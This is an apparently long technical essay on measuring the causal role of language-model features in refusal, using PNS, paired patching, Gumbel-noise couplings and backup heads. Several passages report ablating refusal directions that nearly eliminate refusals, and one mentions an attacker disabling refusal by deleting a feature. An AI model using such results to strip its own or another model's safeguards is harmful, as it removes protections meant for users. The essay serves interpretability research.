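| Causes refusal | 40 | 30 |
| Prevents refusal | 10 | 0 |
| No difference: always refuses | 30 | 40 |
| No difference: never refuses | 20 | 30 |
| Refusal rate with the feature | 70% | 70% |
| Refusal rate without it | 40% | 40% |
| Average effect | 30 points | 30 points |
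| Usual verdict | "It works" | "It works" |
| PNS | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Someone summarizing an ordinary patching experiment would report the two refusal rates, or the difference between them, and conclude that the feature works. That summary would be identical for A and B. Given only the rates, PNS could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60. At the upper end, the feature would cause refusal on 60 prompts and prevent it on 30, and the model would refuse the other ten with or without the feature.

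The average effect equals PNS minus the prevented share, so it is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for A and 0.30 − 0 = 0.30 for B. Removing A to make the model more willing to answer would unblock 40 requests but block 10 new ones. The paired records identify those 10, so the researcher can read them and look for something they have in common.

Some papers report a flip rate, which counts every output that changed in either direction. It would be 50% for A and 30% for B. This rate combines refusals that the feature causes with refusals that it prevents. PNS is the mean of the flip rate and the average effect: (50% + 30%)/2 = 40% for A, and (30% + 30%)/2 = 30% for B. A reader can therefore calculate PNS from a paper that gives both figures for the same prompts, even without the individual records.

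Other researchers already count the pairs as part of a statistical test. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and how adding clinicians' guidance to the prompt changes those responses. The guidance lowers the activations' component along the refusal direction. To test whether this decrease affects the responses, the researchers subtract its average from the component in runs without guidance and add it back in runs with guidance. They compare yes-or-no outcomes on matched prompts using an exact McNemar test, which ignores prompts whose outcome stayed the same and checks whether the rest changed more often one way than the other.

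For A, the test would compare 40 with 10, and for B, 30 with 0. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But a feature that caused refusal on 30 prompts and prevented it on another 30 would show no effect in this test, although its PNS would be the same as B's. The test measures the average effect, but it uses the two numbers needed for PNS, so researchers who run it could report them too.

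### A count from a published experiment

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, published such a count for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model. They showed it factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They then ablated 16 sparse-autoencoder units. They had chosen units that ranked highly in two lists: those most closely aligned with a probe for truth, and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The results for 800 statements were:

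| | "True" after ablation | "False" after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "True" before ablation | 624 | 86 |
| "False" before ablation | 4 | 86 |

Here the behaviour is the answer "True", and the units count as present unless they are ablated. The units caused the behaviour on 86 statements and prevented it on four, so PNS is 0.108 and the average effect is 0.103. Based on the rates alone, PNS could have been as high as 0.215. PN is 86/710, or 0.12, so the model would have given most of its "True" answers without these units. PS is undefined because, under this definition, the units are never absent in an ordinary run.

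Tiwari and colleagues ablated random sets of 16 units to see how many answers any small edit would flip. This flipped about 1% of answers, but it is a weak control because removing those units barely changed the model's predictions. A better control is the 16 units most closely aligned with the probe. Removing them took away more than twice as much of the activation but flipped only 6% of answers in repeated tests, compared with 12% for the chosen units, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

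The same runs give a different PNS if the behaviour is answering *correctly*. Accuracy fell from 40.3% before ablation to 33.0% after, which implies that 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one and 16 turned a wrong answer into a correct one. PNS for correct answers is therefore 0.09, and the units prevented a correct answer on 2% of statements. Removing the units did not make the model more honest overall, which cannot be inferred from the 11% flip rate alone.

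### When pairing adds nothing

If a feature never prevents the behaviour, as with B, PNS equals the average effect. Researchers usually need the paired runs to check this, but sometimes the rates are enough. The share of prompts where the feature prevents a refusal can't exceed the refusal rate without the feature or the answer rate with it, so when either rate is close to zero, the rates almost determine PNS.

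*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) ablated a refusal direction computed from the tokens of each model's written reasoning. On 487 prompts, this lowered the refusal rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 93.4% to 3.5%. Because the model refuses only 3.5% of prompts without the direction, the direction can prevent refusal on at most 3.5%, so PNS is between 0.90 and 0.93. The range can also be narrow when the effect is smaller. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 38.7% to 0.4%, so PNS is between 0.383 and 0.387. Pairing would therefore add very little for either model, though PNS here refers to the paper's overall judgment of each prompt, based on the average harm score over repeated responses, and not to any single response.

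*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows a case where the rates determine PNS exactly. Before any ablation, GPT-2 completed every sentence with the right name. Removing 15 features at once left it correct on 98% of the prompts. Because the model always succeeded with the features intact, PNS for the whole set is the share of prompts where it failed without them, which is 0.02.

That number also leaves out most of the features' effect. Ablating a single feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the name it promotes was the right answer. The average logit difference before ablation was 3.71, so the model could still choose correctly after a drop of that size.

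The opposite problem arises when a model can't do a task at all. It then fails whether or not a given feature is present, so every feature has a PNS of zero. For this reason, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* checks whether the metric can change. It also measures the log-probability of the correct continuation, which can rise or fall even when the model gets every answer wrong.

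Pairing matters most when an intervention increases a behaviour on some prompts and decreases it on others, and how often this happens varies a lot between behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested steering on 36 sets of two-answer questions. The share of samples whose logit difference moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. The researchers ran every question with and without steering, so they could obtain PNS from the same data by counting how often the logit difference changed sign in each direction.

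### The objection that nobody can verify such claims

Joshi and colleagues wrote in a February 2026 paper that claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". If that applied to paired runs, it would rule out PNS, which consists entirely of such claims.

Their argument uses Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs. Association concerns what occurs together, intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the next. Joshi and colleagues place most ablation and patching results on the intervention rung. A counterfactual, they say, requires three steps:

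- *Abduction* infers, from what happened, the unrecorded background factors that explain it.
- *Action* changes the cause.
- *Prediction* works out the new result while keeping the background factors fixed.

In their view, standard activation patching performs only the action, because researchers lack the structural model needed for the other two steps.

Nobody can record everything about a patient's body that affects how a drug works, so abduction is guesswork. But with greedy decoding, the prompt and the weights determine the output, and the researcher has both, so there is nothing left to infer. The network itself serves as the structural model, and running its later layers after the edit is the prediction step.

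Joshi and colleagues ask, as an example, what a model given "The Eiffel Tower is in" would have output if its layer-5 activation had taken the value from the Colosseum prompt. A researcher can find out by copying that value into the Eiffel Tower run and letting the model finish. They also define necessity for a single input as a difference between the model's ordinary output and its output with a component ablated, both of which anyone with access to the weights can produce. They list as an open question when activation patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual. It always does when decoding is greedy and the edit is fully specified.

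A counterfactual must state what is held fixed, including whether later layers recompute after the edit. The researcher chooses this when writing the claim, so the claim can still be checked.

The objection does apply to papers that publish only average effects, since these don't determine what would have happened on any one prompt. Overclaiming may be common. Joshi and colleagues used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. The objection also largely applies when a model samples its outputs, because the random draws are then a background factor that the experimenter has to hold fixed.

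Part of the disagreement may be about the word "counterfactual". A different abstract for the paper, listed by ICML, describes counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples" and current studies as often unable to verify them. Running the same prompt a second time can't verify a prediction about a different prompt. But PN, PS and PNS use Pearl's meaning, in which a counterfactual is about the case at hand.

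### What a second run leaves open

Running a prompt a second time with one edit shows exactly how that edit changes the model's response to that prompt. If the model refuses a request for a phishing email but complies once the researcher removes the feature, the feature, as defined by that edit, caused that refusal. The PNS of 0.40 for feature A is also exact for the 100 listed prompts. Whether it holds for other prompts depends on how the researcher chose those 100.

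The second run also doesn't show that the feature is the only possible cause. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who patched what looked like the correct direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. They got the same change by activating a different direction at right angles to the first. Paired counts could give both directions a high PNS, and we couldn't tell from them which direction the model ordinarily uses.

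The reverse error is also possible. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that tests of this kind can entirely miss a cause when several causes are each enough to produce the effect. If two features can each trigger a refusal, the model still refuses when either one is removed alone, so the prompt goes into the "always refuses" row for both. That row is accurate about each removal, but it doesn't show that neither feature contributed to the refusal.

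Establishing what a feature means requires controlled supervision. Joshi and colleagues point out that a feature may correlate with honesty in one set of examples only because the honest examples are also more formal. Telling the two apart requires examples in which honesty changes and formality doesn't. Paired runs can't replace this supervision, because they never use the feature's label. Tiwari and colleagues' 16 units caused the answer "True" on 86 statements, and that count would be the same whether the units represent truth or just a tendency to say "True".

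## Sampled outputs, where only bounds remain

Chatbots usually sample tokens at random instead of decoding greedily, so a prompt has two refusal probabilities, p₁ with the feature and p₀ without it, rather than a single response type. A researcher can estimate both probabilities by running the prompt many times.

Greedy decoding doesn't avoid the problem, because its results can misrepresent how the model behaves when it samples. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and removing the feature lowers the probability of refusal from 0.55 to 0.45. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely token, so the prompt counts as a case where the feature causes refusal, although the sampled refusal rate fell by only 10 points. If removing the feature instead lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still refuses under greedy decoding and the prompt counts as "no difference",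 although the sampled model now answers 45% of the time instead of 5%.

### One prompt, two probabilities

For a prompt with p₁ = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.4, a case is now the prompt together with one set of random draws. The prompt's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is therefore the share of these sets of draws on which the model would refuse with the feature and answer without it. That share depends on the coupling, the rule relating the random draws in the two runs.

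Suppose the model decides by drawing a number between 0 and 1. With the feature, it refuses if the number is below 0.7, and without it, it refuses if the number is below 0.4. The feature changes the decision for numbers between 0.4 and 0.7, so PNS is 0.3.

If the rule for the run without the feature changes so that the model refuses when the number is above 0.6, the model still refuses 40% of the time in that run. But the feature now causes refusal for every number below 0.6 and prevents it for every number above 0.7, so PNS is 0.6. If the model instead draws a new number for the second run, PNS is the chance that it refuses with the feature and answers without it, which is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

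| How the draws are related | PNS | PN | Share prevented | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, same direction | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Fresh number for each run | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Same number, opposite direction | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The top and bottom rows are the bounds that an experiment alone places on PNS for a single prompt. The two bounds were equal under greedy decoding, but random sampling makes them differ.

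### The Gumbel-max trick

Recent work on language models has mostly used one particular coupling. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that separates the randomness from the model's own computation. To pick a token:

1. The model computes a logit for every token, as usual.
2. The sampler draws a separate random number for every token from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a number below x is exp(−exp(−x)).
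3. It adds each number to that token's logit.
4. It picks the token with the highest total.

Each token has the same probability as in ordinary sampling. The numbers from the second step, called the noise, contain all the randomness, so anyone who stores them can reuse them after changing the model.

For example, suppose the reply must open with "Sorry" or "Sure". With the feature, their logits are 1.85 and 1.00, which makes "Sorry" 70% likely. Adding noise of 0.50 for "Sorry" and 0.70 for "Sure" gives totals of 2.35 and 1.70, so the model refuses. Removing the feature lowers the logit of "Sorry" to 0.60 and its probability to 40%. With the same noise, the totals are 1.10 and 1.70, and the model says "Sure", so the feature caused the refusal on this draw.

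Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, built a causal model on this trick to examine whether patients would have fared differently under a treatment policy learned by a computer. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used it to see how the rest of a text would have read if one part, such as the name of a story's protagonist, had been different. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, also applied it to changes inside the language model, which is what a claim about a feature requires.

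Usually nobody has stored the noise behind a text. Many sets of noise could have produced it, so Ravfogel and colleagues draw one at random from those that fit. At each position in the text:

1. They draw a total for the token that actually appeared. The highest total follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, so they draw from that.
2. For every other token, they draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the token's own logit and cut off at the winning total.
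3. They subtract each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

They then run the edited model from the start, adding the recovered noise to its new logits. If the new text is longer than the original, they draw fresh noise for the extra positions. Repeating the procedure can give a different text, because the original text only partly determines the noise. For the reply that opened with "Sorry", about 43% of repetitions would give "Sure", which is the PN in the table's first row.

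### Why shared noise gives the lower bound

That match with the first row holds for any choice between two tokens. The model refuses when the logit of "Sorry" plus its noise exceeds the logit of "Sure" plus its noise. In the example, this happens with the feature if the noise for "Sorry" minus the noise for "Sure" is above −0.85, and without the feature if it is above 0.40. Any draw that passes the second test also passes the first. The feature therefore never prevents a refusal on this prompt, and PNS is p₁ − p₀. If the feature lowers the refusal probability instead, it never causes a refusal and PNS is 0. Hence

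shared Gumbel noise: PNS = max(0, p₁ − p₀)

independent draws: PNS = p₁(1 − p₀)

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves both formulas for comparing two models, which has the same structure as comparing one model with and without a feature. The proof for shared noise covers every sampler with counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if the change multiplies the different token's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the original's. Oberst and Sontag introduced this property and proved that it implies monotonicity when there are two possible outcomes.

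Replaying Gumbel noise for a two-way choice assumes monotonicity within each prompt, though a researcher may not notice. The replay can't provide evidence that the feature never prevents a refusal there, because the method rules out prevention in advance.

### Longer texts

A refusal is rarely a single two-way choice, because the judge evaluates the whole response. Once the two runs differ in a token, the sampler adds the same noise to logits that follow different text.

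Suppose the model first writes "Is this harmful?" with the feature and "Is this safe?" without it. It then samples "Yes" or "No" with equal probability and refuses or complies accordingly. The refusal rate is 50% with or without the feature, so the formula for a single choice gives a PNS of 0. But the shared noise produces the same word in both runs. "Yes" leads the model to refuse with the feature and comply without it, while "No" does the reverse. PNS is therefore 0.5, the highest value these rates allow. If the two runs had chosen between different pairs of words, such as "Yes" or "No" in one and "True" or "False" in the other, the noise for the two choices would be unrelated and PNS would be 0.25, as with independent draws.

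Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much editing a model changes whole texts. For each edit, they gave the original model the first five words of each of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, let it write up to 25 more tokens, and then generated text from the edited model using the same sampling noise. An edit that left every probability unchanged would have reproduced the text exactly.

The most precise edits came from MEMIT, a method that changes a model's weights to alter a single fact. One edit made GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, place the Louvre in Rome, and another made it place koalas in New Zealand. Even these edits produced a normalised edit distance of 10% to 15% on sentences that mostly had nothing to do with museums or koalas. Steering towards honesty or a different gender changed the text more, as did training the model to follow instructions, after which one sentence described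 an Egyptian weightlifter as a squash player.

These results are good evidence that the edits had side effects, because the text could not have changed otherwise. The amount of drift is harder to interpret, because a small shift in probability can change one early token, and every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

A second experiment used 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the replayed sentences placed the Louvre in Rome, and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. If placing the Louvre in Paris is the behaviour and the unedited weights are the cause, PN is about 0.55 under this coupling. PN might be higher with prompts that didn't mention Paris, as three of the thirteen used here did. Many of the changed sentences also differed in other ways. For example, a museum established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard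 le Gendre became one established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

### A convention that no data test

No experiment can show which coupling is correct, because a test would have to compare the same draw with and without the feature, and the coupling itself defines what counts as "the same draw".

Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with another common sampling method. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per outcome, each as long as the outcome's probability, and picks the outcome whose stretch contains a random number. The order of the stretches is arbitrary. In their example, the second of four outcomes occurs, and they ask what would have happened under a different action. One order gives the third outcome and another gives the fourth. Both orders produce every outcome with the right probability under either action, so no data could distinguish them.

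The strongest argument for shared Gumbel noise is that a feature with no effect on the probabilities gets a PNS of zero. With independent draws, such a feature gets a PNS of 0.25 on any prompt where the model refuses half the time, because two independent draws often disagree. But Gumbel noise is not the only choice that would work, since Haugh and Singal (2022) showed in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that other mechanisms are counterfactually stable too. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice with what they call "an appeal to precedent", citing a model of human decisions that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and people pick the option with the highest total. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes this model reproduce a language model's probabilities.

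Beckers prefers independent draws. In his view, people who use a language model treat its sampling as pure chance, and the details of the random-number generator are irrelevant. If a computer seeds its sampler with the time, replaying the actual random numbers would make the answer depend on the day of the run. On this view, what the model would have written for a different prompt is whatever it writes when given that prompt. Beckers leaves changes inside the model to later work, but the same reasoning would apply to them.

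*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* shows that this kind of independence reduces PN and PS to single numbers. For one sampled prompt, PN becomes 1 − p₀ and PS becomes p₁. According to the paper, the assumption is appropriate when everything that influences the outcome is observable, but not when a hidden factor affects the outcome under both settings. Sampling noise is such a factor only if one regards it as part of the case rather than as pure chance, so the original disagreement returns.

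Beckers's rule keeps the original output if nothing changes, but even the slightest change to the prompt produces a new, independent draw. If the rule were applied to features, an edit that moved a refusal probability from 0.500 to 0.501 would appear to change about half the outputs.

In practice, the coupling may depend on the software. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, implements the Gumbel-max trick, so running two versions of a model with the same random seed couples their outputs in this way. Switching to a different sampler could change a feature's PNS without changing the probability of any response.

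The ranking of two features can depend on whether the runs with and without each feature share sampling noise or use independent draws. Suppose one feature raises the refusal probability on a prompt from 0 to 0.3, and another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. If the only possible outputs are refusing and not refusing, shared noise gives PNS values of 0.30 and 0.20, while independent draws give 0.30 and 0.36.

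Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a similar effect when ranking whole models. They put 500 questions, ten times each, to six versions of Meta's Llama and had GPT-4o judge which answers were better. The 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the draws were independent, but ranked first alone when the models shared noise, with an average win rate of 36.7% against the copy's 35.6%. A win rate is the share of draws on which one model's answer beats another's, so, like PNS, it depends on the coupling.

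An average difference does not depend on the coupling, but shared noise can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate it. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy between two Llama models. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but there was none for very different models, because their scores were not correlated even with shared noise. A model with one feature removed is usually very similar to the original, so replaying the seed is a sensible way to estimate the feature's average effect.

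### Agents and their surroundings

Replaying noise is harder to justify when a model acts as an agent, choosing actions instead of only writing text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Replaying the noise to find what the agent would have done if it had met a lion makes it more likely to pick option 2 again, but in the lion's version of the game, option 2 is to face the animal.

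Pona and colleagues therefore carry over the meaning of the action, such as whether it was cautious, instead of the noise. They tested this on 250 short biographies written by GPT2-XL, before and after steering the model from male to female subjects. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with replayed noise and in 4% with their method. Because the method is designed to preserve the profession, the lower figure shows that it works as intended, not that the changes under replayed noise were wrong. If the method carried over refusal as the meaning, it would be a poor way to measure PNS for refusal, because it would favour a second refusal.

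The case for shared noise is better when an agent's surroundings are also random. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station. To predict what would have happened with different instructions, they replayed the agent's token noise and used a simulator to infer the state of the network. Their average error for data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they reran the whole system with the new instructions. They defined the correct answer as a rerun with the same random seed, which favours their method. But it makes sense to hold the positions of the phones fixed, because they are facts about that occasion in a way that the random numbers inside a sampler are not.

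Other researchers avoid choosing a coupling. Haugh and Singal consider a court that wants the probability that scans would have saved a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for them. They compute the lowest and highest PN over every mechanism that fits the known probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives direct formulas for such limits in systems that move from state to state, which makes the limits practical to compute for large problems. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for error in the estimated probabilities.

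### Bounding prompt by prompt

The same approach applies to features. The bounds can be much narrower if researchers calculate them for each prompt before averaging. Suppose that half the prompts have a refusal rate of 0.9 with the feature and 0.1 without it, and the other half have the reverse.

| | Rate with feature | Rate without | Lowest PNS | Highest PNS | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
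| First half | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Second half | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average over prompts | | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| From pooled rates only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | |

The pooled rates give an average effect of zero, which is consistent with a feature that does nothing. The rates for each prompt show that the feature causes refusal in at least 40% of cases. Since the average effect is zero, it also prevents refusal in at least 40% of cases.

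Multiplying the pooled rates as if the draws were independent gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is outside the possible range. The two runs share a prompt, so even if the draws are independent, multiplying the rates is valid only within each prompt.

The width of the range for a single prompt equals the smallest distance from either rate to 0 or 1. Rates of 0.9 and 0.1 leave a range 0.1 wide, and the earlier rates of 0.7 and 0.4 leave one 0.3 wide. If either rate is exactly 0 or 1, PNS has a single value whatever the coupling. The coupling therefore matters only for prompts on which the model's behavior varies between samples both with and without the feature. If a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers each request, researchers can report a narrow range without settling the argument about noise.

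Estimating rates prompt by prompt introduces its own error. Suppose a feature has no effect on a prompt that the model refuses half the time, and a researcher runs the prompt ten times with the feature and ten times without. The two observed rates will usually differ by chance. The lower bound counts only differences in one direction, so chance differences don't cancel across prompts, and the bound will average about 0.09 instead of zero. This error shrinks with more runs per prompt, but not with more prompts. When a single token determines the outcome, the researcher can avoid the error by computing that token's probability from the logits.

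### Other cases where only bounds are available

Many papers publish only rates, even for greedy runs, where an exact count was possible. For sampled outputs, a table with two rates per prompt would be enough to calculate the narrower bounds.

Researchers also often remove a feature on one set of prompts and insert it on another, as in the 2024 refusal experiments. Suppose removal lowers refusal from 95% to 10% on harmful requests, and insertion raises it from 5% to 90% on harmless ones. If the feature is naturally present on all harmful requests and absent on all harmless ones, PNS is between 0.85 and 0.90 for each set. PN then describes only the harmful requests and PS only the harmless ones, so a claim that the feature is "necessary and sufficient" combines facts about two populations. Calculating one PNS for both sets together requires deciding how much weight to give each. The 90% and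 the 10% come from different requests, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the two rates for one set of prompts.

People who can reach a model only through an interface can't replay noise, because Corvelo Benz and colleagues' method needs the probability of every possible next token. Independent reruns don't need these probabilities, which Beckers counts as a major advantage. If the developer provided a switch for the feature, outsiders could run each prompt repeatedly with it on and off and calculate the bounds. Without a switch, they can observe only how often the model refuses, and they can learn nothing about the feature from this unless the developer publishes the rates with and without it.

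## Features that back each other up, combine or reverse

A feature can have a low probability of necessity (PN) for refusal because it has little effect, or because another feature would cause the refusal in its absence. PN alone doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't show whether a feature works only in combination with another, or whether its effect would reverse at a higher strength.

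### Either feature, or both

Suppose a model refuses a prompt if feature A or feature B is present. B is present on a share b of prompts, independently of A.

- PN concerns prompts where A is present and the model refuses. Removing A stops the refusal only if B is absent, so PN = 1 − b.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns prompts where A is absent and the model answers. B must be absent too, or the model would have refused. Adding A therefore always produces a refusal, and PS = 1.
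- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) covers all prompts. A makes the difference wherever B is absent, so PNS = 1 − b.

Now suppose that the model refuses only if both features are present.

- If A is present and the model refuses, B must be present as well. Removing A always stops the refusal, so PN = 1.
- If A is absent, the model answers. Adding A produces a refusal only if B is present, so PS = b.
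- A makes the difference wherever B is present, so PNS = b.

The table gives these values for a rare B and a common B. The last column gives the value for the two features as a set, which is the share of prompts that the model refuses when both are present and answers when both are absent.

| Refusal requires | b | PN of A | PS of A | PNS of A | PNS of A and B as a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
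| Either feature | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Either feature | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both features | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both features | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

When either feature is enough to cause the behavior, the PNS of A falls from 0.9 to 0.2 only because B has become more common. Similar PNS values, such as 0.9 and 0.8, can also come from opposite mechanisms, which PN and PS distinguish. A PS of 1 with a low PN suggests that something else can replace the feature, while a PN of 1 with a low PS suggests that the feature works only in combination with something else.

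PN is even more fragile if the two features often appear together, as they might if both respond to flagrant requests. For example, B might be present on 10% of all prompts but on 80% of those that contain A. If either feature is enough on its own, the PNS of A is still 0.9, but its PN drops to 0.2. Ablating A on prompts that contain it would then make A look nearly irrelevant.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the two arrangements as OR gates and AND gates and concludes that methods based mainly on removal cannot fully recover the OR gates.

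### Overdetermination and pre-emption

In an example from Ned Hall, which Mueller applies to neural networks, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. A test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still shatters. This is an example of overdetermination, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes as a standard term for causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

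In an example of pre-emption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers.

A backup feature can work like Billy's rock. Suppose that on every harmful request A is present, B is off, and the model refuses. B switches on only when A is removed. Removing A then leaves every refusal in place, so the PN of A is 0, even though A caused all the refusals. Removing B alone also changes nothing, since B was already off. If the researcher removes A *and* holds B off, every refusal disappears.

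The PN of A is thus 0 if B can respond to the edit and 1 if the researcher holds B at its ordinary value. Both figures are correct. A developer would use the 0 to judge whether an attacker could disable refusal by deleting A, and the 1 to identify what produces refusals in ordinary use.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found pre-emption in large language models but had not yet shown true overdetermination. He argued that several causes of one effect usually add up in a neural network, so each one's contribution can be measured. This helps with a graded measure such as a logit difference, but much less with a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal score is above zero, and A and B each add 2 to it.

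| Request | Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Refusal requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagrant | −1 | 1 | 3 | Either feature |
| Borderline | −3 | −1 | 1 | Both features |

Feature A always adds exactly 2 to the score. But when both features are present, removing A makes the model answer the borderline request, while it still refuses the flagrant one. The same two features can be redundant on one prompt and jointly necessary on another, so researchers should report the change in the score as well as the number of refusals.

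### Self-repair in language models

Pre-emption became a practical problem for interpretability when researchers noticed that models partly make up for what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. The ablations still reduced the model's preference for its original answer on average, so the compensation was only partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads across ordinary training text, and described it as imperfect and noisy.

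The best-studied case is a task in which GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help write the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three, and the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at the outputs they produce without the ablation lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

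Insertion and removal also give different results for these heads, much as PS and PN do in the worked example. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, inserted one name mover's output from an ordinary run into runs on prompts with unrelated names. This raised the logit difference by 2.58, whereas overwriting the same head in ordinary runs lowered it by only 0.29. The heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when inserted but a clear effect when removed, because they need other heads to act on what they detect.

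The newer paper *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that backups switch on at all. It tested four models on whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their ordinary values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured what 81 later components contributed at each step. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the neurons' signal, whereas a backup that switches on would have contributed a steady amount and then jumped. Of those 68 components, 52 either worked against the signal from the start or moved in the opposite direction as it changed.

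On this account, B stops counteracting A when A is removed, rather than taking over its role. The evidence covers one task and a single output token, but the account fits Gong and colleagues' figures better than describing the backup heads as "dormant", since those heads were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation.

The dispute doesn't affect PN itself, which counts refusals however the model produces them, but it does affect the choice of an "absent" value. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, removes very different amounts of signal from different prompts. For some prompts, it pushes the neuron past its value for the opposite statement. A PN based on such an ablation therefore averages over removals of different sizes that the researcher did not choose.

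A backup may not exist at all. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models and reran the same search on what was left. It found no compact replacement, though the search could have missed a diffuse one. Even heads labelled "backup" may not act as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested four such heads that behave like name movers, and three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

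### Probabilities for sets of features

The remedy is to compute PN, PS and PNS for sets of features and report them beside the single-feature figures. In the pre-emption example, A and B each have a PNS of 0 over the harmful requests, but together they have a PNS of 1. A reader can tell from these three numbers that the features back each other up. The single-feature figures are still needed because the PNS of the set is also 1 when both features are required.

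Two features have four joint settings. The unedited run covers one of them, so three more runs per prompt give the probabilities for each feature alone and for both together. Ten features have 1,024 settings, so running them all soon becomes impractical. Removing each feature alone and then the whole set takes fewer runs, but this only works if the researcher already knows which features belong in the set.

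Dormant backups are hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, local influence on the output and ablation effect, so no score built from these measurements can tell them apart. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with the main components working and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect increases. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates rather than the number of combinations.

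On the GPT-2 task, this ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score from the intact model. To check whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads, the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar harm, and the figure fell to 40%. The method worked less well on other mechanisms and prompts. Its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

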